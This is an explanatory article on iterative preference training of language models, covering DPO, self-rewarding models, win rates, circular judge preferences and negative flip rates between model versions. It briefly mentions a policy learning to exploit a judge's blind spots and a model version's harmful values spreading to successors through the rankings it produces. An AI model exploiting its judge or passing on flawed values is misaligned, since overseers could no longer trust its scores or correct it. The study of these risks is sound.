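# Iterative alignment and inconsistent response quality

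## What is iterative alignment, and what does one model generation pass to the next?

Iterative alignment trains a language model in rounds, where each round uses data that models from earlier rounds wrote or judged. A model answers a set of prompts, and a person, a program or a model marks some of the answers as better than others. Training on those marks produces a new model, which answers the next set of prompts. Each model in this series is called a *generation*.

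Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example responses. Preference training comes after both and uses comparisons between responses, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one. Human comparisons are still expensive, which is a large part of the appeal of having earlier models supply the data.

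### From a preference to a training loss

Each data point is a preference pair, made up of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The pair includes no score, so a narrow preference between two good answers looks the same in the data as an overwhelming preference for a good answer over a useless one.

The standard mathematics, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number for how good $y$ is as an answer to $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

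$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The rater picks the better response 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. When the difference is 0, the rater picks each response 50% of the time. Some labels are therefore wrong under this model, including 27% of those at a difference of 1.

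A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards from pairs. Developers often take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the *policy*, which is the model under training seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, to maximise

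$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the policy matches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed *reference model*, and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this departure is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy can collapse to a handful of high-scoring answers.

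Their own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But solve the equation for the reward, put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, and $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its weights), and the reference model. Write $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the policy implicitly gives a response. The loss is then

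$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both changes measured from the reference model. The KL penalty is still present in the ratio of the policy to the reference model, as what *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls an implicit constraint.

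DPO is still in use. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines two open training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Both run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

### One round, step by step

Plain DPO works through a fixed dataset once. The iterative version repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
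2. Label them, so that each prompt yields at least one chosen and one rejected response.
3. Train on the resulting pairs, with DPO or a similar loss.
4. Put the new model in the place of the old one and return to step 1.

Responses sampled from the model being trained are called *on-policy* data, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as an on-policy method because it trains on such data. Strictly, the data becomes slightly off-policy during each round, because the model's weights change while the preference pairs stay the same.

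He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write the loop down formally. Let $\pi_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds. It supplies the responses for the next round and also serves as that round's reference model. If training solves each round exactly, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the labels of round $t$ imply. Applying the formula over and over gives

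$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

The rewards from all the rounds add up. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it ends up from the first model, since the reference model is updated along with the policy. A mistaken reward from an early round also stays in the total until a later round subtracts it. If a quirk in the labels multiplies the odds of a flawed answer over a sound one by 1.5 in every round, those odds rise about fivefold after four rounds.

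### Four roles for an earlier model

An earlier model can influence its successor by generating the candidate responses, comparing or scoring them, serving as the reference model, or providing the starting weights. Experiments with similar descriptions often differ in which of these roles the earlier model fills.

The model that generates the responses limits what a round of training can teach. If all its responses to a prompt are poor, the chosen one is merely the least poor. The judge only ranks the responses, but its ranking determines the direction of every update. The loss measures gains relative to the reference model. The starting weights carry over everything the old model learned, including faults that no preference pair addresses.

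### A model that judges its own responses

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the same model to write answers and grade them. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. The fine-tuned model was their first generation, $M_1$.

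A separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and $M_1$ produced four responses to each. $M_1$ then scored each response out of five on a rubric that awarded points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. Because the scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each response. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs, and training $M_1$ on them with DPO produced $M_2$. $M_2$ then wrote and scored its own responses, which gave 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$.

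To compare generations, the researchers had GPT-4 choose between the models' responses to 256 test prompts. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie when its verdict changed with the order. $M_2$ won 55.5% of the comparisons with $M_1$ and lost 11.7%. $M_3$ won 47.7% against $M_2$ and lost 12.5%. Both steps are clear improvements, but in each, GPT-4 preferred the older model's response on about 30 prompts. These may be what the literature calls negative flips.

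Each model also graded better than the last. On human-ranked responses held out from training, $M_1$ ordered 78.7% of pairs the same way people had, $M_2$ 80.4% and $M_3$ 81.7%, although the team added no further grading examples after the start. This suggested that a model could give its successor better labels than those it had learned from.

One reason for caution is that the average response more than doubled in length between $M_1$ and $M_3$, and judges tend to favour longer ones. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, also fell from 35.5% to 31.9% over the same two steps. A blind human comparison confirmed the upward trend, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers were the raters. Yuan and colleagues called the results preliminary because they had run the procedure in a single setting and stopped at the third model.

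Later work focused on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes Meta-Rewarding, a successor method in which the model also grades its own gradings. The argument is that if the judge stops improving, the policy can learn to exploit its blind spots. Self-rewarding methods had also done poorly on mathematics, which *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses by having the model judge individual reasoning steps. The theoretical paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simpler version with no rubric. The reward for a response is the log-probability that the current policy already assigns to it, so a mistake earns a high reward if the model is confident in it.

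### Answers that a program can check

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a largely overlapping team, had a program judge the responses instead of the model. They used problems with known answers, including about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and the program compared each solution's final number with the known answer. Solutions with the right number became chosen responses and the rest became rejected ones, giving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The previous generation supplied the starting weights and was also the reference model.

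Pang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 70B over four rounds, and its accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Refreshing the model seems to help beyond the effect of adding data, because doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. The gains still shrank quickly, which the team interpreted as a ceiling, especially since every round reused the same problems.

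They added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Without it, the first round reached only 61.8%. Under plain DPO, the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected solutions, which can widen while both probabilities drop.

Pairs also get harder to find as the model improves, because every pair needs a worse response. Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in rounds three and four, hoping to get enough wrong answers. When the Olmo 3 developers upgraded the models that wrote their candidate responses, training on the new pairs worked no better than training on the old ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) says this was probably because the responses had all become too good to contrast with one another.

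Checking an answer with a program gives a much more reliable label than a model's opinion, but only for what the program checks. A solution that reaches the right answer because two errors cancel is still labeled as chosen, including its faulty steps.

### What carries over when the weights do not

Both projects carried the weights forward from round to round, so they cannot show how much a model inherits through the data alone. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of data and weights. In its DPO experiments, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. These labels are *source-based*, meaning that they depend only on which model wrote each response, and nobody compared the texts. One version of the experiment continued each cycle from the latest weights, while another restarted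 each cycle from the initial model, so that only text passed from one generation to the next.

| Procedure | Author of the responses | Basis of the label | Reference model | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Previous model | Previous model's scores | Previous model, by DPO's usual convention | Previous model |
| Pang and colleagues | Previous model, plus some human-written solutions | Match with the known answer | Previous model | Previous model |
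| Roe and colleagues, continued weights | Previous model (chosen), initial model (rejected) | Source | Previous model | Previous model |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted weights | Previous model (chosen), initial model (rejected) | Source | Initial model | Initial model |

"Generation" can mean a training round inside one project, as in everything described so far, or a released version, such as Llama 3 after Llama 2. Rounds follow one another closely and change little besides the data. Between releases, a developer may replace the pretrained base, the data mixture and the training method at once. In that case the weights do not carry over, but text and rankings can. Roe and colleagues write that almost all current pipelines include a preference stage, and that earlier generations either write the candidate responses for it or rank them.

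At least one developer, Anthropic, says openly that its models help produce training data for their successors. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The accompanying post, *Claude’s new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data, including responses that fit its values and "rankings of possible responses", and that all of this "can be used to train future versions". The post does not say how much of the training data Claude produces this way, or how Anthropic checks the rankings. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that a given version of Claude "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views", and stresses that people must be able to correct these before they proliferate. Such values or views could spread through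 the rankings that version produces for its successor.

A developer can also use responses from another developer's models. For part of its DPO data, the Olmo 3 team marked responses from a large Qwen3 model as chosen and responses from a very small one as rejected.

### When the label is wrong

DPO cannot distinguish a correct label from a reversed one. Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. When a round begins with the policy equal to the reference model, every pair has a weight of one half. Later, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 if the policy agrees with the label by a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 if it disagrees by the same margin. This is usually sensible because it concentrates training on what the policy has yet to learn. But if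 the label is reversed and the policy has learned from other pairs which response is better, the pair gets more weight the more strongly the policy favors the better response.

There may be many such pairs. $M_1$, the judge for the first self-rewarding round, disagreed with people on 21.3% of the held-out pairs. At that rate, it would have mislabelled roughly 840 of the round's 3,964 training pairs. The true figure could well be lower, since the best and worst of four responses may be easier to tell apart than two arbitrary ones. When many pairs bear on the same behaviour, random errors tend to cancel, but systematic errors, such as those caused by a bias towards long answers, do not.

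Labeling responses by model version also introduces errors. If $M_2$'s response had been marked as chosen in all 256 comparisons with $M_1$ because $M_2$ is the better model, the labels would have agreed with GPT-4's judgments on 142 prompts, contradicted them on 30, and recorded a preference on 84 where GPT-4 found no winner. $M_2$ is still the better model, but that fact doesn't identify the 30 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred $M_1$'s response, so the training process can't use it to correct those labels.

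## How can a model win on average and still lose on many responses?

Each request draws just one response from a model's distribution, so a newer model can be better on a prompt and still lose a given comparison. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a fresh response from the new model beats a fresh response from the old model on prompt $x$, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rate $W$ is the average of this chance over prompts:

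$$W = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)\big], \qquad p(x) = \Pr(y_{\text{new}} \succ y_{\text{old}} \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{tie} \mid x)$$

If the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same two texts, $p(x)$ includes that randomness too. In the self-rewarding experiment, $M_2$'s win rate over $M_1$ was 72% by this count (55.5% wins plus half of the 32.8% ties). Very different patterns of $p(x)$ across the 256 prompts could have produced that number.

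### Two ways to win 60%

Suppose the win rate is 60%. In the uniform case, $p(x)$ is 0.6 on every prompt. In the split case, the new model always wins on 60% of prompts and always loses on the other 40%. Real models presumably fall between these extremes.

An evaluation that takes one response from each model per prompt cannot separate the two cases. Either way, a randomly chosen prompt produces a win with probability 0.6, so the results look the same however many prompts the evaluation covers. A second, independent comparison on each prompt does separate them:

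| | New model wins both | One win each | New model loses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform case | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Split case | 60% | 0% | 40% |

More generally, if there are no ties, the new model wins both comparisons on a share $\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = W^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p(x))$ of prompts, so two comparisons per prompt are enough to estimate how much $p(x)$ varies. Identifying the prompts where the new model tends to lose takes more comparisons. With ten per prompt, the new model loses all ten on about one prompt in 10,000 in the uniform case, and on every losing prompt in the split case.

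Both models have to write new responses each time, because asking the judge again about the same two texts measures only the judge's consistency. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) called the judge four times per comparison, twice with the responses in each order. But they used stored outputs from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, so averaging the verdicts reduces the judge's noise but does not measure the variation between responses. The 30 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred $M_1$'s response to $M_2$'s are ambiguous for the same reason. $M_2$ may have become worse on those prompts, or it may have happened to write a poor response that time.

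The split case is worse for users. In the uniform case, everyone is more likely than not to get a better response than before, and someone who gets a bad one can try again. In the split case, a person whose work falls in the losing 40% gets a worse response every time. The split case is also worse for training. Suppose a developer marks the new model's response as chosen on every prompt. In the uniform case, 40% of the labels for each prompt are wrong, but most are right, so the errors partly cancel as more pairs accumulate. In the split case, the labels on 40% of prompts are always wrong, and more data reinforces the errors. But a developer who finds those prompts can address the problem, for example by keeping the old model's responses there.

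Direct measurements of $p(x)$ for successive generations seem to be rare. The closest evidence is about models' choices, not their written responses. For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items, such as two jokes or two cities. They found that a model's overall ranking can look stable while individual samples follow quite different rankings, so the one sample a user sees may not match the overall ranking.

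### Overlapping bell curves

Even a solid improvement leaves a lot of losses. Suppose the quality of each model's responses follows a bell curve, both curves have the same standard deviation, and the new model's mean is $d$ standard deviations higher. Draw one response from each model independently. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances add. The new model therefore loses with probability

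$$\Pr(\text{new model loses}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations still loses about 36% of comparisons, and a gain of 1 loses about 24%. Cutting losses to 5% takes a gain of about 2.3 standard deviations. In the other direction, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gain of only 0.36.

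The 36% figure can describe either of the earlier cases. If the spread is within each prompt, so that both models' responses to the same question vary in quality, then $p(x)$ is 0.64 for every prompt, as in the uniform case. If the spread is between prompts and each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, then the new model always loses on the same 36% of prompts, as in the split case. The second case assumes that the two models' scores are unrelated across prompts. In practice, a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for its successor, which makes losses rarer. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the loss rate falls to 31%.

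A mixture of the two is probably more realistic, and it shows how little one can learn from the win rate. Suppose the within-prompt spread stays at 1 and the average gain at 0.5, but the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The overall loss rate rises only from 36% to 39%, but the share of prompts on which the new model is worse on average rises from zero to 31%.

Good labels do not remove the overlap either. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, worked out what happens when a model learns by SFT to imitate the preferred response in each pair of its own responses. If training succeeds perfectly, the new model's win rate over the old one is

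$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}\,(a(x,y))\big]$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats another response from the old model. The more the old model's responses differ in quality, the more there is to gain. If the judge always picks the better response and no two responses tie, $a$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is two-thirds. So a model that perfectly imitates correctly labelled winners still loses a third of its comparisons with its predecessor. This makes sense, because the better of two draws beats a third draw two times in three. Imitating the best of four responses would raise the win rate to 80%. DPO can in principle go further, since it also learns from the rejected responses.

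### Better at every threshold

The new model in the bell-curve example is better in a strong sense. Whatever quality threshold one picks, its responses are more likely to reach it. This is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. If $F(q)$ is the probability that a response has quality $q$ or lower, the new model dominates when

$$F_{\text{new}}(q) \le F_{\text{old}}(q) \ \text{ for every } q,$$

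with strict inequality for at least one $q$. Anyone who prefers higher quality then does at least as well on average with the new model, no matter how they weigh an improvement at the bottom of the scale against one at the top.

Even when the new model's distribution of response quality dominates the old model's, the new model can lose many individual comparisons. It would never lose if responses were paired by rank, the best with the best and the worst with the worst. But a user or judge sees one response drawn independently from each model, so a good response from the old model is regularly compared with a mediocre one from the new model.

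Dominance does guarantee a win rate of at least one half. For continuous quality scores, the chance of winning is the average of $F_{\text{old}}$ over the new model's responses. Since $F_{\text{old}}$ never decreases and the new model's responses tend to score higher, this average is at least as large as the average over the old model's responses, which is one half. If the new model dominates on each prompt separately, $p(x)$ is always at least one half, which rules out the split case.

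Dominance over all prompts pooled together is much weaker. Suppose that each model gives a fixed response to each of five prompts, with these quality scores:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the new model's scores are 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it dominates the old model overall. It also wins on four of the five prompts, but on the fifth the score drops from 5 to 1.5. If that score dropped to 0.5 instead, the new model's average would be lower than the old model's, but its win rate would still be 80%, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of wins and losses. Anyone training a model for dominance therefore has to specify whether they mean dominance on each prompt or only overall.

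### Wins that do not chain

If each generation beats the one before it, it's natural to assume that the latest also beats the first. It may not. Take three generations whose responses have the following scores, each equally likely:

- Generation 1: 3, 5 or 7
- Generation 2: 1, 6 or 8
- Generation 3: 2, 4 or 9

Generation 1 has scores of 3, 5 and 7, generation 2 has 1, 6 and 8, and generation 3 has 2, 4 and 9, so all three average 5. Generation 2 beats generation 1 in five of the nine possible pairings, because 8 beats all three scores and 6 beats two. Generation 3 beats generation 2 in five of nine, because 9 beats all three scores and 2 and 4 each beat the 1. But generation 1 also beats generation 3 in five of nine, because 3 beats the 2, and 5 and 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4.

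A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would see two improvements, each with a 56% win rate, and be back where they started. If the cycle keeps repeating and each new generation's scores are lowered by a further 0.1, no comparison between neighbours changes, because their original scores always differ by at least 1. After thirty generations, every model has beaten its predecessor five times in nine, but the average score has fallen from 5 to 2.

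These numbers are contrived, and it is unclear how often real training runs come close to them. A cycle cannot form if the models' scores follow independent bell curves, because the model with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. It also cannot form if each model dominates the last. Cycles need distributions of different shapes, for instance when one model is steady and another gives mostly mediocre responses and an occasional excellent one. Comparing each new generation with the first as well as the previous one is an easy precaution.

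Cycles can also arise across prompts, even if each model always gives the same response to a given prompt. Suppose the models rank A > B > C on one prompt, B > C > A on another, and C > A > B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

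### Judges with circular preferences

In all these examples, the judge is perfectly consistent. Model judges add cycles of their own when they compare three fixed responses to one prompt and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes each response has a hidden reward, only noise can produce that pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested LLM judges for non-transitive preferences on AlpacaEval, using groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close. The higher rate is relevant to iterative alignment because neighbouring generations are often close in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had non-transitive preferences on 21–23% of instructions regardless of the gap, and on over 96% of instructions at least one of its preferences depended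 on which response came first. Response order doesn't fully explain the non-transitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order never changed its preference.

Other researchers have since measured the problem in different settings. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in sets of four or five responses to questions from two chat benchmarks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to open-ended questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries written by eight systems.

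| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Non-transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions, for a given trio of models | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instructions, for a given trio of models | 20.9–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Sets of four or five responses | 15.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Trios of answers | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 Scout | Trios of answers | 12.2% |
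| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trios of answers | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including Llama 3.1 70B | Trios of summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |

These rates are not directly comparable. Llama 3.1 70B has a rate of 15.2% in one study and 0.8% in another, partly because Wang and colleagues also counted contradictory ties, where the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. These ties made up most of the inconsistencies they found. The rate fell to 4.4% when they used the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss, added up over both orders.

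Gupta and Kumar's results vary widely between documents, which can't be seen from their averages. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33–67% of documents had at least one cycle. This sounds worse than it is, because eight summaries form 56 trios and a document counts if even one of them is cyclic. But on one document, 30% of Mistral Small's trios were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from random verdicts. With only 30 documents, it is hard to know how common such cases are.

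All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger judges may well be more consistent. The problem is less likely to be pure noise. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain the choices they collected, including some from models released in 2026, and rejected this in nearly all cases. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the collected choices better than a single ranking did. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that models' judgments of described moral violations also often fitted no single scale, although human moral judgments have passed tests of this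 kind.

How a developer should handle cycles in preference data depends on their cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method for removing cycles, with guarantees that assume they come mainly from random errors around a true ranking. The paper acknowledges that some cycles are genuine, for example when one response is more accurate and another more creative. Collecting more judgments can average out random errors but won't settle which quality matters more.

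Cycles between individual responses mostly disappear when researchers average over many prompts. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three that beat one another in a cycle, as long as the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. But the rankings still depended on the opponent. When the researchers ranked all 20 models by win rate against each possible opponent in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking.

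Yuan and colleagues built preference pairs from scores, but a model's scores can conflict with its direct comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this happened on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, for example when it gave the lower score to the response it preferred. The chosen response in a pair can therefore depend on whether the developer asks for scores or a direct comparison.

### The case for win rate

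Despite these problems, Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that makes sense on the basis of preference data alone. They start from how such data is produced. Someone picks a prompt, two models each give a response, and a judge prefers one. They then set two conditions for a score that evaluates a model against an opponent.

The first is that, with just one prompt and one possible response from each model, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. The second is that the score must weight everything by how often it occurs. If a developer mixes two sets of prompts half and half, the score on the mixture must be the average of the scores on the two sets. The same must hold for mixtures of models and mixtures of opponents. Since any distribution is a mixture of single prompts and single responses, these conditions determine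 the score completely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(\Pr(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ comes from the model, $y_0$ comes from the opponent, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

Win rate has an advantage over some common alternatives because it measures the responses that the model actually writes. One alternative is to check how often a model assigns more probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one in a stored dataset. A model can improve on that measure while shifting towards bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The DPO loss has the same weakness, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between training checkpoints by win rate instead.

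Averaging is already one of the argument's premises. Someone who cares about the worst-served prompts would reject the condition on mixing prompts, and counting the prompts where $p(x)$ is below one half violates the condition on mixing models. If the judge has a firm preference between any two texts, the probability inside $h$ is always 0 or 1, so the uniform and split cases both score $0.6\,h(1) + 0.4\,h(0)$ for every $h$ the argument permits.

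The argument also doesn't specify the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath show that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best possible model is the same against every opponent. That assumption is demanding because it requires A to beat C 77.8% of the time if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The judges above don't even reliably prefer A to C when they prefer A to B and B to C. The result also applies only to the best possible model. The three generations in the earlier example beat one another in a circle even though their responses fit on a single scale.

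Finally, the conclusion applies to preference data alone, and developers often have other information. The win rates in the self-rewarding experiment did not show that the models were getting worse at factual questions. The researchers found this only because they also ran a test with known answers.

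## How often does an update make individual responses worse, and can that be prevented?

A test with known answers shows how many responses an update made worse, and which ones. A *negative flip* is a prompt that the new model handles worse than the old one did. On a question with a known answer, this means that the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Researchers coined the term in 2021 for image classifiers and soon applied it to language models.

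The *negative flip rate* (NFR) is the frequency of negative flips, but studies divide by different totals. Suppose the old model is right on 70 of 100 prompts and the new one gets 10 of those 70 wrong. Dividing by all 100 prompts gives an NFR of 10%, which is the share of all requests that get worse. Dividing by the 70 that the old model had right gives 14.3%, which is the risk that a prompt that used to work will stop working.

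Neither number says whether the new model is better overall, because that also depends on how many prompts it fixes:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share of prompts fixed} - \text{share of prompts broken}$$

If the new model fixes 15 of the other 30 prompts, its accuracy rises to 75%. If it fixes only 5, its accuracy falls to 65%. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the same in both cases. Some flips are also likely between any two imperfect models. If an old model with 70% accuracy and a new model with 75% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, 17.5% of prompts would be negative flips (70% × 25%).

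When there is no right answer, researchers usually count a negative flip whenever a judge prefers the old response. This definition is much broader because it includes good responses that became slightly less good. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues measured negative flips on both kinds of task across four model updates in *MUSCLE* (2024). On questions with definite answers, 2–12% of all prompts flipped. On summaries, where they counted any drop in word overlap with a reference summary, the rate was 33–55%.

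### Flip rates between released models

The most recent broad measurements are in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026). Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks: two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), and two tests of writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

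The table gives the NFR over the questions that the old model answered correctly, followed in brackets by the change in overall accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Qwen2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
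| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cases, but all 30 had negative flips. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong and about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed right, a net gain of 63 questions from nearly 800 changes. The negative flip rate (NFR) over all 3,000 questions was 12.2%, about half the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Gemma 2 scored 32 points higher than its predecessor on MATH but still failed 17.7% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

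Some of the highest rates probably reflect guessing. GPQA offers four options per question, and the models' accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of the old models' correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so the new models could easily get those questions wrong. The models also had to answer both multiple-choice tests without reasoning first. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 answered most questions correctly, and Qwen3 got only 31 of those 1,196 questions wrong.

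All of these models are small by current standards, the newest dates from April 2025, and none used a reasoning mode, so frontier models may well have different rates. Releases also differ in more than their preference training, so these results cannot show how many flips came from that stage. Each figure covers only one update, and flips can accumulate or cancel over several updates.

### Real regressions and noise

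A model that gets a question right 60% of the time will sometimes get it wrong, even if the model hasn't changed. In theory, greedy decoding removes this randomness, but in practice some remains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command. The score changed between right and wrong on 1.3% of them. Moving the same model to different hardware or serving software raised this to 2.4–2.8%.

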